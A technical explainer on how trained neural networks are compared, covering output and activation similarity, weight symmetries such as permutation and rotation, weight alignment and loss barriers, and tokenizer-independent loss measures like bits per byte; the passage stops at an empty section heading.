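# Comparing Trained Neural Networks: Training Data, Outputs and Internal Structure

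## What is compared when two trained models are compared

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers acquired in training rather than on rules written by a programmer. Comparing two trained networks means finding out how far they agree in their outputs and in the internal steps that produce them. Researchers do this to see how a change of training data affected a model, or to check whether something they found inside one network also holds for another. The second purpose belongs to interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. It is harder because training does not label a network's internal parts or put them in a fixed order, and two networks that do the same job may arrange them quite differently.

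### How training produces a model instance

A network's architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of units (neurons) in each layer, and which outputs feed which inputs. It does not fix the strengths of the connections, called weights, of which a large model has billions. Training usually starts from random weights. A training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs were, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the outputs less wrong, and repeats. The Pythia models, a family of openly released text models often studied in this field because their training data and intermediate stages are public, went through 143,000 such steps, each on 1,024 passages of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost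 all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Each finished training run produces one model instance. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines an instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. The definition should also include the training procedure, because two runs with different step sizes end at different weights even if everything else is equal.

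Some of these ingredients are random, and a single number, the seed, sets the random choices. Two seeds give two instances of the same recipe. For the Pythia models, the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. It also changes the passages themselves, because the training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into passages of fixed length (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). Models trained on "the same data" with different seeds therefore get the same documents divided into different passages.

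### What is inside a network

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes, depend on the input. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the table of its activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

Most large text models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to one another. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

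Attention heads move information from one token to another, and each layer has several working in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head at a given position in the text reads the residual streams at all positions up to that one, gives some more weight than others, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Some heads have a function that is easy to describe. Trott studies heads that put most of their weight on the token immediately before the current one, which is useful to track when predicting the next word.

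Researchers try to explain what happens inside a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction or pattern in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that together carry out a task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) popularized both terms in *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In an early layer they found neurons that respond to curved lines, each tuned to a different orientation. In a later layer they found a neuron that detects cars, and traced its connections back to features for wheels and windows. The wheel features excite the neuron when they appear at the bottom of its field of view, and the window features when they appear at the top.

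### Five levels of comparison

Two instances can agree at one level and differ at another, and each level demands something different of the pair.

| Level | What the researcher compares | What the two models need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned connection strengths | Layers of matching shape, and a way to pair up their neurons |
| Outputs | The answers to a set of inputs | The same inputs and the same set of possible answers |
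| Activations | A layer's response to a set of inputs | The same inputs, or inputs that correspond one to one |
| Features | The properties that directions in the activations stand for | Inputs in which those properties occur, in a form each model accepts |
| Circuits | The components that carry out a task | A task that both models perform, and a test of what a component does |

Weights are a poor starting point for comparing two trained networks, although they are all that training produced. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two small networks that learned to tell points inside an ellipse from points outside it, both with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden neuron in such a network defines a straight line across the plane, and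 the lines of neurons with the same number in the two networks differed in both position and angle.

The same problem applies to circuits. If a researcher finds that head 1 in layer 3 does a certain job, that finding identifies the head's position in only one instance of the model. Trott notes that nothing in the standard transformer would lead the head at the same position in another instance to do the same job, even when architecture and data are identical. A claim that two models have "the same" circuit therefore needs another basis, which must at least include a definition of what the components do.

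Comparing features by correlation can produce false matches. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector. Their activations would rise and fall together on ordinary photographs, so correlation would pair them even though they represent different things.

### Functional and representational similarity

Most of the literature compares models by their outputs or activations. Functional similarity is agreement between two models' outputs, and representational similarity is agreement between their activations under a stated measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of both, treats each as a comparison of two tables. For N inputs, a classifier with C categories produces an N × C table of outputs, and a layer with D neurons produces an N × D table of activations. A similarity measure takes one table from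 each model and returns a score.

The output and activation tables need different handling. In the output tables, each column has a fixed meaning. If column 7 is "cat" for one model, it is "cat" for the other, so the researcher can compare the entries directly. In the activation tables, column 7 is just each model's seventh neuron, and the two neurons need not correspond. A measure for activations therefore has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order of the columns, and the researcher has to decide which differences those are. A measure that ignores column order is unsuitable for outputs, because it would treat a model that is certain every picture shows a cat as equivalent to one that is certain every picture shows a dog.

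Similarity of outputs (functional) and similarity of activations (representational) cannot substitute for each other. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models' outputs differ substantially, their activations must also differ in some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Similar outputs, however, can come from dissimilar activations. Two recent papers seem to conflict on whether similar activations imply similar outputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show with two-layer linear networks that either kind of similarity can occur without the other.

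Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "function". The first paper is about whether the information in two representations is equally usable for predicting a given output, whatever the original network did with it. Braun and colleagues focus on what the network itself computes. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has the weights for "cat" and "dog" swapped in its last layer. Their internal representations are the same, and so equally informative, but the networks disagree on every picture of a cat or a dog.

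Both kinds of comparison require running the two models on the same inputs, called probe inputs, and the score depends on these inputs as well as on the models. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy examples produce agreement that would not hold on harder or more unusual ones. They also report that a widely used similarity measure rates two models as alike on photographs of faces even if one relies on hair and the other on eyes, because these properties occur together in nearly every such photograph. The score dropped sharply when researchers generated artificial images that separated the properties.

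Identical probe inputs can also make for an unequal comparison when a text model is compared with its chat version. Chat models expect conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which the original model was not trained on. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) examines the usual practice of giving the chat model templated text and the original model plain text, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. Across three model families, the formatting alone inflated the effective rank of the difference, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations had moved, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. A researcher who overlooked this would conclude that the changes from safety training were far more diffuse than they were.

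### From a new seed to a new modality

How much two trained models have in common depends on which parts of their training recipes differ. Most published comparisons fall into one of five cases, ordered here from most to least similar.

Two models can share an architecture, data source and training procedure and differ only in their random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seed can also determine whether training works. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight runs differed only in starting weights and data order, and three of them failed to converge.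 Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ended between 21.6 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five.

**A model and its fine-tuned version.** Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data than the original training used. The new model starts from the old one's weights, so neuron 7 in the new model developed from neuron 7 in the old one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) relies on earlier work reporting that layer inputs stay consistent during fine-tuning. Separately trained networks, by contrast, may express comparable representations in different coordinate systems. Subtracting activations is therefore a reasonable way to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. For the same reason, some tools built for the original model also work on the fine-tuned one. *Verbalizing Activation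 Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a tool for describing activations in words, trained on the original model, still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, with noticeable degradation only for the largest model.

Shared ancestry does not make every change between models readable, though. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports its main result in its title, but the same analysis did not clearly outperform a baseline on the ordinary chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. The actual training data for those models was not public, so the study used a substitute and may have missed traces that were present.

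Some comparisons keep the training data the same and vary the architecture. The Pythia family supplies fairly clean examples, since its models differ in size but share their training documents. Pairs from different companies are messier because their training data also differs, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may differ too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, gives the example of "1989", which may be a single token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. Before activations can be compared, a program has to match corresponding positions in the two token sequences. The paper's program succeeded more than 99% of the time on 1,000 samples of text.

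Two models trained on different data or for different tasks may still accept the same inputs, but their training encourages them to learn different things. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors form in several image networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, rather than the more usual ImageNet, which is organised by object. They called their evidence anecdotal.

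**Different modality.** If one model works on text and the other on images, for example, no input suits both. Some researchers still expect such models to become similar. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the idea is that an image and its description are two views of the same world, so capable models of either kind may arrive at similar abstractions.

### A text model beside an image classifier

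Functional similarity in the strict sense cannot be measured between GPT-3, OpenAI's text model of 2020, and InceptionV1, because the two models share neither inputs nor outputs. GPT-3 takes in a sequence of tokens and InceptionV1 a grid of pixels, so no probe input works for both. GPT-3 produces a probability for every token that might come next, while InceptionV1 produces a score for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. Matching these outputs by word helps little, since "dog" is an everyday word in text and ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds.

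GPT-3 has 96 layers and InceptionV1 has 22, so there is no way to tell which layers correspond. GPT-3's residual stream has the same width at every layer and holds a separate list of numbers for each token. InceptionV1 has no residual stream or attention heads. Its layers vary in width, and each holds a list of numbers for every position on a grid over the image.

Inputs can still be paired by meaning. A researcher collects photographs with captions, gives the photographs to the image model and the captions to the text model, and reduces each response to a single row of numbers. The two resulting tables have the same number of rows, and row 12 in each corresponds to the same scene. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this method with 1,024 image-text pairs to compare 12 language models with 17 image models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The difference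 in width between the tables is easier to handle. Many measures work with tables of different widths, and for the others, Klabunde and colleagues note that one can pad the narrower table with zeros or compress the wider one.

Choosing which layers to compare is harder. GPT-3 and InceptionV1 would offer 2,112 combinations of layers, and researchers often try every combination and report the highest score. Some combinations will score well by luck, so *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* checks its scores against 500 random shufflings of the image-caption pairs. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* adds that the highest score doesn't show where in the two networks the resemblance lies. The comparison also depends on the people who wrote the captions. A vague caption gives the text model less information about the scene than the image model has, so a low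 score may be due to the caption.

### Why it matters whether a finding carries over

Sharkey and colleagues hold that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other goals, such as controlling it more precisely. They hope for tools that would let developers monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning or predict how a system will act in untested situations.

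Work toward such tools is done on particular networks, and the same authors say that the vast majority of it has concerned three families: convolutional image networks like InceptionV1, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. They call it a somewhat open question how far the results apply elsewhere. Trott describes this as a sampling problem. When researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2, they need grounds for saying which other language models are likely to have it. Psychologists who test a few hundred people at least know which population they hope to describe, but nobody has settled what the population of language models is or what a representative sample of it would look like.

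Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits affects what kind of research is worth doing. Olah and colleagues, who suspect that they do (the universality hypothesis), draw an analogy to biology. If every species had cells made of entirely different parts, a general science of cells would have little point, and biologists would study a few important species one by one. Similarly, if findings about one network mostly don't apply to others, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year."

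## Why identical behaviour can come from different weights and activations

Two networks with different weights can behave identically for several reasons, one of which is that the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. A change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input is called a symmetry of the network. Because of these symmetries, a network's behaviour never determines a unique set of weights. This is an example of non-identifiability, which means that the available evidence fits several different internal structures equally well.

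### Symmetries of the weights

The simplest symmetry is reordering the hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, a first weight matrix W₁ turns the input x into one number per hidden unit, each unit applies the same function η to its number, and a second matrix W₂ combines the results into the output W₂η(W₁x). *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) represents a reordering as a permutation matrix P, which replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The output stays the same because η treats all units alike, so they can be reordered before or after it is applied, and Pᵀ restores their old order before W₂ combines them. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

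Whether a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output depends on the activation function η. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If all its incoming weights and its bias grow tenfold, its output does too, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten gives the next layer exactly what it received before. Any positive factor works, but a negative one would make the unit respond to inputs that used to leave it at zero. Smoother functions such as GELU, common in transformers, don't scale in proportion and so lack this symmetry. The gated layers of many recent language models partly have it. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) points out that one branch of such a layer enters only by multiplication, so the next matrix can cancel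 any rescaling of that branch.

Attention heads add more ways to change the weights without changing the output. Their order is arbitrary because the layer sums their outputs. Within a head, the attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key weight matrices, so applying an invertible matrix to one and its inverse to the other leaves the scores unchanged. The value and output weights have the same freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use to keep track of word order, removes most of this freedom for the query and key weights. It inserts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on how far apart the tokens are, so only invertible matrices that commute with this rotation still cancel. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters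 in the invertible matrix from 16,384 to 128.

A transformer's residual stream has a rotational symmetry, which *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) used to shrink language models. Every layer reads from the stream through one weight matrix and writes to it through another. If the normalisation step before each reading matrix is RMSNorm, we can apply any rotation to the weights that write to the stream, including the token embeddings, and the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it, without changing what each layer or the whole network computes. This works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor, and rotation does not change that length, so the reverse rotation still cancels the original one after normalisation.

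Normalisation steps usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, the gain, and the argument then no longer holds. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), a quarter turn from (0.6, 0.8). With gains of 2 and 1, the original network passes on (1.2, 0.8), but the rotated one passes on (−1.6, 0.6), which turns back into (0.6, 1.6), a different vector. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix and then setting them all to 1 leaves the output unchanged and allows the stream to be rotated. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

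If the gains stay where they are, there is much less freedom to change the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that, as long as the gains distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that preserve behaviour are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Even these changes make coordinate numbers meaningless. Sweeney applied such a change to the language model TinyLlama and to several steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors' effects changed by less than 0.00003 on average, but the positions of each vector's ten largest coordinates had almost no overlap with those before the change.

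Designers can break the exact symmetries, for instance by fixing some of each neuron's weights at random values so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues show that approximate symmetries can still remain. Real inputs vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, so a neuron with no connection to one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's value from other pixels that vary with it. Different neurons can then compute the same functions on the data the network receives. However, some functions require larger weights in one neuron than in another. Since training tends to keep weights small, separate runs can assign features to neurons in the same way.

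### A three-input example

Reordering and rotation preserve the distances between a layer's activations, so inputs that were close together stay close together, but rescaling can change those distances. A network with two hidden units that computes x₁ + x₂ can illustrate the difference, using the test inputs a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1).

In the plain version, the first-layer weights are the identity matrix, so the hidden activations equal the inputs, and the readout weights are (1, 1). In the stretched version, the first-layer weights are diag(10, 0.1), which multiply the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1. The readout weights are (0.1, 10), which undo this scaling.

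| | Plain network | Stretched network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for a | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Hidden activations for b | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Hidden activations for c | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Outputs for a, b, c | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Distance from c to a | 1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from c to b | 1 | 10 |

Someone who saw only the stretched network's activations would conclude that it treats c as almost the same as a and very different from b. Nothing in the task supports that conclusion, and swapping the factors 10 and 0.1 would lead to the opposite one. More behavioural tests would not settle the question, because the two networks give the same output for every input. Only some similarity measures ignore this kind of stretching.

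### Which solutions fix the similarities between inputs

Braun and colleagues worked out how much of this freedom remains when the network must meet further requirements. Like the example, their networks have two linear layers, with hidden activations W₁x, output W₂W₁x and no function η in between. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output, so replacing W₁ and W₂ with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. In the example, Q is diag(10, 0.1). If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, weights minimise the training error exactly when W₂W₁Σxx = Σyx, where Σxx describes how the inputs vary together and Σyx describes how the targets vary with the inputs.

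From this equation they derived formulas for all the optimal solutions, regardless of which algorithm finds them. They then divided the solutions into four overlapping classes, according to what each solution minimises besides the training error. The last column of the table concerns the similarity matrix, which holds the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Here, the size of a matrix means the sum of its squared entries.

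| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Do the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Yes |

General and least-squares solutions can stretch the information the task needs and carry information it does not need, as long as the readout cancels the unneeded information. Their hidden activations can therefore form almost any pattern. For a task in which a network had to place 16 items in a hierarchy of categories, Braun and colleagues found a solution with zero training error whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. In this solution, the similarities between the items' activations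 were unrelated to the hierarchy.

Within each of the two minimum-norm classes, the activations on the training inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not change their dot products. The dot-product matrix generally differs between the two classes. In the hierarchy task, the minimum-representation-norm matrix followed the hierarchy, while the minimum-weight-norm matrix mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

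In the addition example, the formulas show that even the plain network is not minimal. Its squared weights add up to 4 and those of the stretched network to about 200, but the minimum is about 2.8. The network that reaches this minimum gives a and b identical hidden activations, because the task requires the same output for both, and gives c activations twice as large in the same direction. The minimum-representation-norm solution has the same arrangement at a different scale. The task fully determines the representation in both solutions, and neither representation distinguishes a from b.

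Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network toward the minimum-norm classes. Low error on new data does not, because the output for a new input also depends only on the product W₂W₁. A network that generalises well can therefore stretch its hidden layer as much as one that generalises badly. Robustness to input noise does not favour these classes either, because the noise passes through the whole map and the expected extra error is proportional to the size of W₂W₁. It favours least-squares solutions, which ignore input directions that never occurred in training, but does not constrain how the map is divided between W₁ and W₂.

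Noise in the weights is different because it enters each layer separately. The hidden activations multiply any error in a readout weight, and the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer. In the example, adding 0.1 to the first readout weight raises the output for a from 1 to 1.1 in the plain network and from 1 to 2 in the stretched network. Random noise of suitable strength in each layer adds an average error that grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂. Only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so they are the most robust to this noise.

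The class of solution can also make a comparison between networks misleading. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's, the score depended mainly on the two networks' classes of solution and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

### How far the result reaches beyond linear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the optimal solutions for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, so Braun and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. In one simulation, they adjusted a trained network until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set. This condition is weaker than in the linear case because the scores behind the labels could change.

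A stricter experiment used changes that preserve the outputs exactly. Starting from networks trained from eight random initialisations, they made four kinds of altered copy:

- with rescaled units
- with extra units that have no outgoing weights
- with duplicated units that share the original's outgoing weights
- with first-layer changes along input directions that never occur in the training data

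Only the last kind suffered from noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights harmed the first three kinds more than it did the original networks, though the duplicated networks suffered less because the errors of the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error. This matches the linear theory.

The claim that networks can behave identically but have different representations therefore holds well beyond linear networks, and for ReLU networks it follows from the rescaling symmetry alone. The claim about robustness is less certain outside the linear case. Braun and colleagues proved that requiring robustness to weight noise leaves only one possible similarity matrix in linear networks. For nonlinear networks, the simulations show only that some particular altered representations are fragile, so several different representations might be equally robust.

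The researchers built the strange solutions deliberately, whereas ordinary training from small weights produced representations that followed the task. Braun and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks may often resemble each other because training favours small weights, either explicitly or as a side effect of the algorithm. If so, the resemblance comes from how people train networks, and networks trained some other way could behave identically without it.

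### Aligning the weights of two networks

Alignment methods try to undo the symmetries so that the weights of two networks can be compared. They need information from inside the networks, because behaviour alone isn't enough. Suppose B′ is network B with its units reordered. B and B′ behave identically, so a procedure that used only behaviour would have to pair their units with those of a third network A in the same way, although the correct pairings differ. Sweeney proves the same limitation for symmetries in general.

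Weight matching pairs units from two networks whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced it as one of three methods for reordering one network's units to match another's. The best pairing in one layer depends on the pairings in the neighbouring layers, and no known algorithm finds the best combination efficiently. The program therefore solves for one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers repeatedly.

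Researchers usually test an alignment by averaging the two sets of weights. For example, a network might compute x₁ − x₂ with identity first-layer weights and readout weights (1, −1). A copy with its two hidden units swapped has readout weights (−1, 1). In the averaged network, both hidden units compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both readout weights are 0, so the output is always 0. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging recovers the original network.

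More generally, one can mix the networks in any proportion λ, which traces a straight line between them in the space of weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the largest amount by which the mixture's loss, its average error, exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' losses:

max over λ of L(λA + (1−λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1−λ)L(B)]

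Networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is near zero. Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero-barrier path between independently trained ResNets, a type of image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They argued that trained networks often lie in nearly a single valley of low loss once one accounts for reordering, but they also gave a counterexample.

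Reordering alone does not remove the barrier between transformers. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier of 1.69 when they averaged two of them directly. Weight matching, which here also estimated a rotation of the residual stream, reduced it to 0.36. Learned matching repeatedly mixes the two networks, measures the mixture's loss on real data and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. It reduced the barrier to zero, but left a barrier of 0.45 when only reordering was allowed in the residual stream. Without that restriction, learned matching lowered the barrier between two small language models of the GPT-2 type from 4.35 to 0.41.

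Li and Shen extended learned matching to much larger models. Each of their Pythia pairs has one model trained on the standard text collection and one trained on a version without duplicate documents. The table gives the barriers they measured, relative to the unweighted average of the two models' losses. A dash means they reported no separate figure for weight matching.

| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Li and Shen's method |
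|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-Large) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching, which had helped with the small models, did almost nothing here. Li and Shen's method transforms both networks instead of holding one fixed. They prove that this adds no new alignments, since any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one network. But the method still lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia pair from 0.27 to 0.18. The extra barrier therefore came from a poor search rather than a real difference between the models, and any remaining barrier could have the same cause.

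A low barrier can also make the mixture look better than it is. Li and Shen tuned the language-model alignments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on held-out articles from it. The two largest Pythia models have perplexities of about 13 on this text (lower is better), but a mixture with nine parts of one and one part of the other scored 9.7. The alignment changes the mixtures' outputs but not those of the two original models, so the tuning had probably made the mixtures better at predicting WikiText in particular. The mixtures did poorly on other tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, the billion-weight Pythia got 71% right and the aligned mixture got 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

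Alignment can remove differences in how two networks represent a computation, but not differences in the computation itself. Sweeney looked for the best reordering and sign flips between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of models from Alibaba. On new text, the fitted map predicted the second model's activations worse than a constant guess, and even an unrestricted rotation explained only about 15% of their variation. In a smaller pair from the same two generations, just 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. Models that descend from a common base hardly need aligning, because between 96% and 100% of their coordinates still matched the same-numbered coordinate in the other model.

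Weight alignment also requires models with similar architectures. Theus and colleagues can align transformers of different widths, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, which are also arbitrarily ordered. Li and Shen's method needs compatible architectures, matching dimensions and the same way of splitting text into tokens, which rules out most pairs of language models from different companies.

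## Comparing outputs: answers, errors and tokenizers

Researchers can compare the outputs of models whose weights they cannot align or even see. Many companies offer their models only through an API, which returns answers but keeps the weights private. The models must still have some possible answers in common, because otherwise their outputs could never match.

### Agreement between classifiers

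Two image classifiers that use the same categories are the easiest pair to compare. Their prediction agreement is the share of probe inputs for which both rank the same category first. Researchers call the remaining share disagreement, or churn. Neither figure requires knowing the correct answers.

Agreement ignores confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that assign two categories the probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49). They count as disagreeing although they are almost identical. Models with (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as agreeing. A divergence compares the whole distributions instead. Klabunde and colleagues name the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a common choice. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

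JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where the sums run over the categories. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. The pair that disagrees scores 0.0002 and the pair that agrees scores 0.19.

Near-ties like the first pair could explain why two training runs of the same recipe give different answers. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) tests this with a softer version of churn. It divides each model's probabilities by the largest of them, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the models. As α grows, the measure approaches ordinary churn, where only the top category counts. At α = 1, where all the probabilities count, the distance between runs was still significant, so near-ties were not the whole explanation.

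If two classifiers use different categories, the researcher has to translate their answers into a common set. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared image networks, which had learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, with people, who chose from 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, to assign the ImageNet categories to the 16, and averaged the probabilities within each group. Translation hides some differences, because two networks that name different breeds for the same dog agree once both answers become "dog".

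### Language models with different tokenizers

A language model is also a classifier, with one category for every token in its vocabulary. Two models with different tokenizers have different vocabularies and make predictions at different points in the text. But each still assigns a probability to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm of that product is the total loss, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

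Researchers usually report the average loss per token, or the perplexity, which is e raised to that average. Neither is comparable across tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces spreads the same total loss over more of them. Suppose models A and B read the same 100-byte text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 25 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
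| Perplexity | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Total loss (nats) | 40 | 42.5 |
| Bits per byte | 0.577 | 0.613 |

B looks better per token, but A gave the text a higher probability. The number of bytes belongs to the text and is the same for both models, so dividing by it preserves the order of the total losses. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token in nats / ln 2)

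Unlike comparing activations across tokenizers, comparing bits per byte doesn't require matching token positions. However, bits per byte measures how well each model predicts a text, not how much the two models agree. Two models could have the same average on a collection even if one predicts the prose better and the other predicts the code better.

### What bits per byte leaves uncorrected

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes bits per byte as a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity, which is the common view. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) disputes this using untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, so that the loss per token is ln V. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but reduces the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained model with the best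 score had a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte, far more than the 0.036 that separates A from B. Because the models were untrained, this difference came entirely from the tokenizers. The test does not measure how much of such a difference remains after training.

Fewer bits per byte also need not mean better performance on tasks. Meister trained a 24-layer network with each of 85 tokenizers, using the same documents in the same order. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared each model's bits per byte on four benchmarks with its scores on them. The correlation was strongest, at −0.30, on a set of mathematics problems, and was about zero on a test of grammar. Noise partly explains the weak correlations, since the scores varied across tokenizers only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs.

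Schaeffer and Koyejo also give a structural reason. In a multiple-choice test, the loss on the correct answer is the sum of three terms: one for giving any of the listed options, one for choosing the correct option among them, and one for spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second term. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first.

Bytes are not a neutral unit for comparisons across languages. A Latin letter takes one byte in the standard encoding, while a Khmer character typically takes three. If a model assigns the same probability to a sentence and its translation, and the translation takes twice as many bytes, the translation gets half the bits per byte. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) measures this bias with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another. The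 rank correlation between a language's score and the length of its text in bytes was −0.94. Chinese scored worst because its text uses so few characters that it takes fewer bytes overall, even at three bytes per character.

The paper recommends using the total loss on sentences that are translations of each other, without dividing by anything. This score had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise calls bits per sentence on such text arguably fairer across languages, because it holds the content fixed. Both measures depend on the translations having the same content.

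### Free text and missing probabilities

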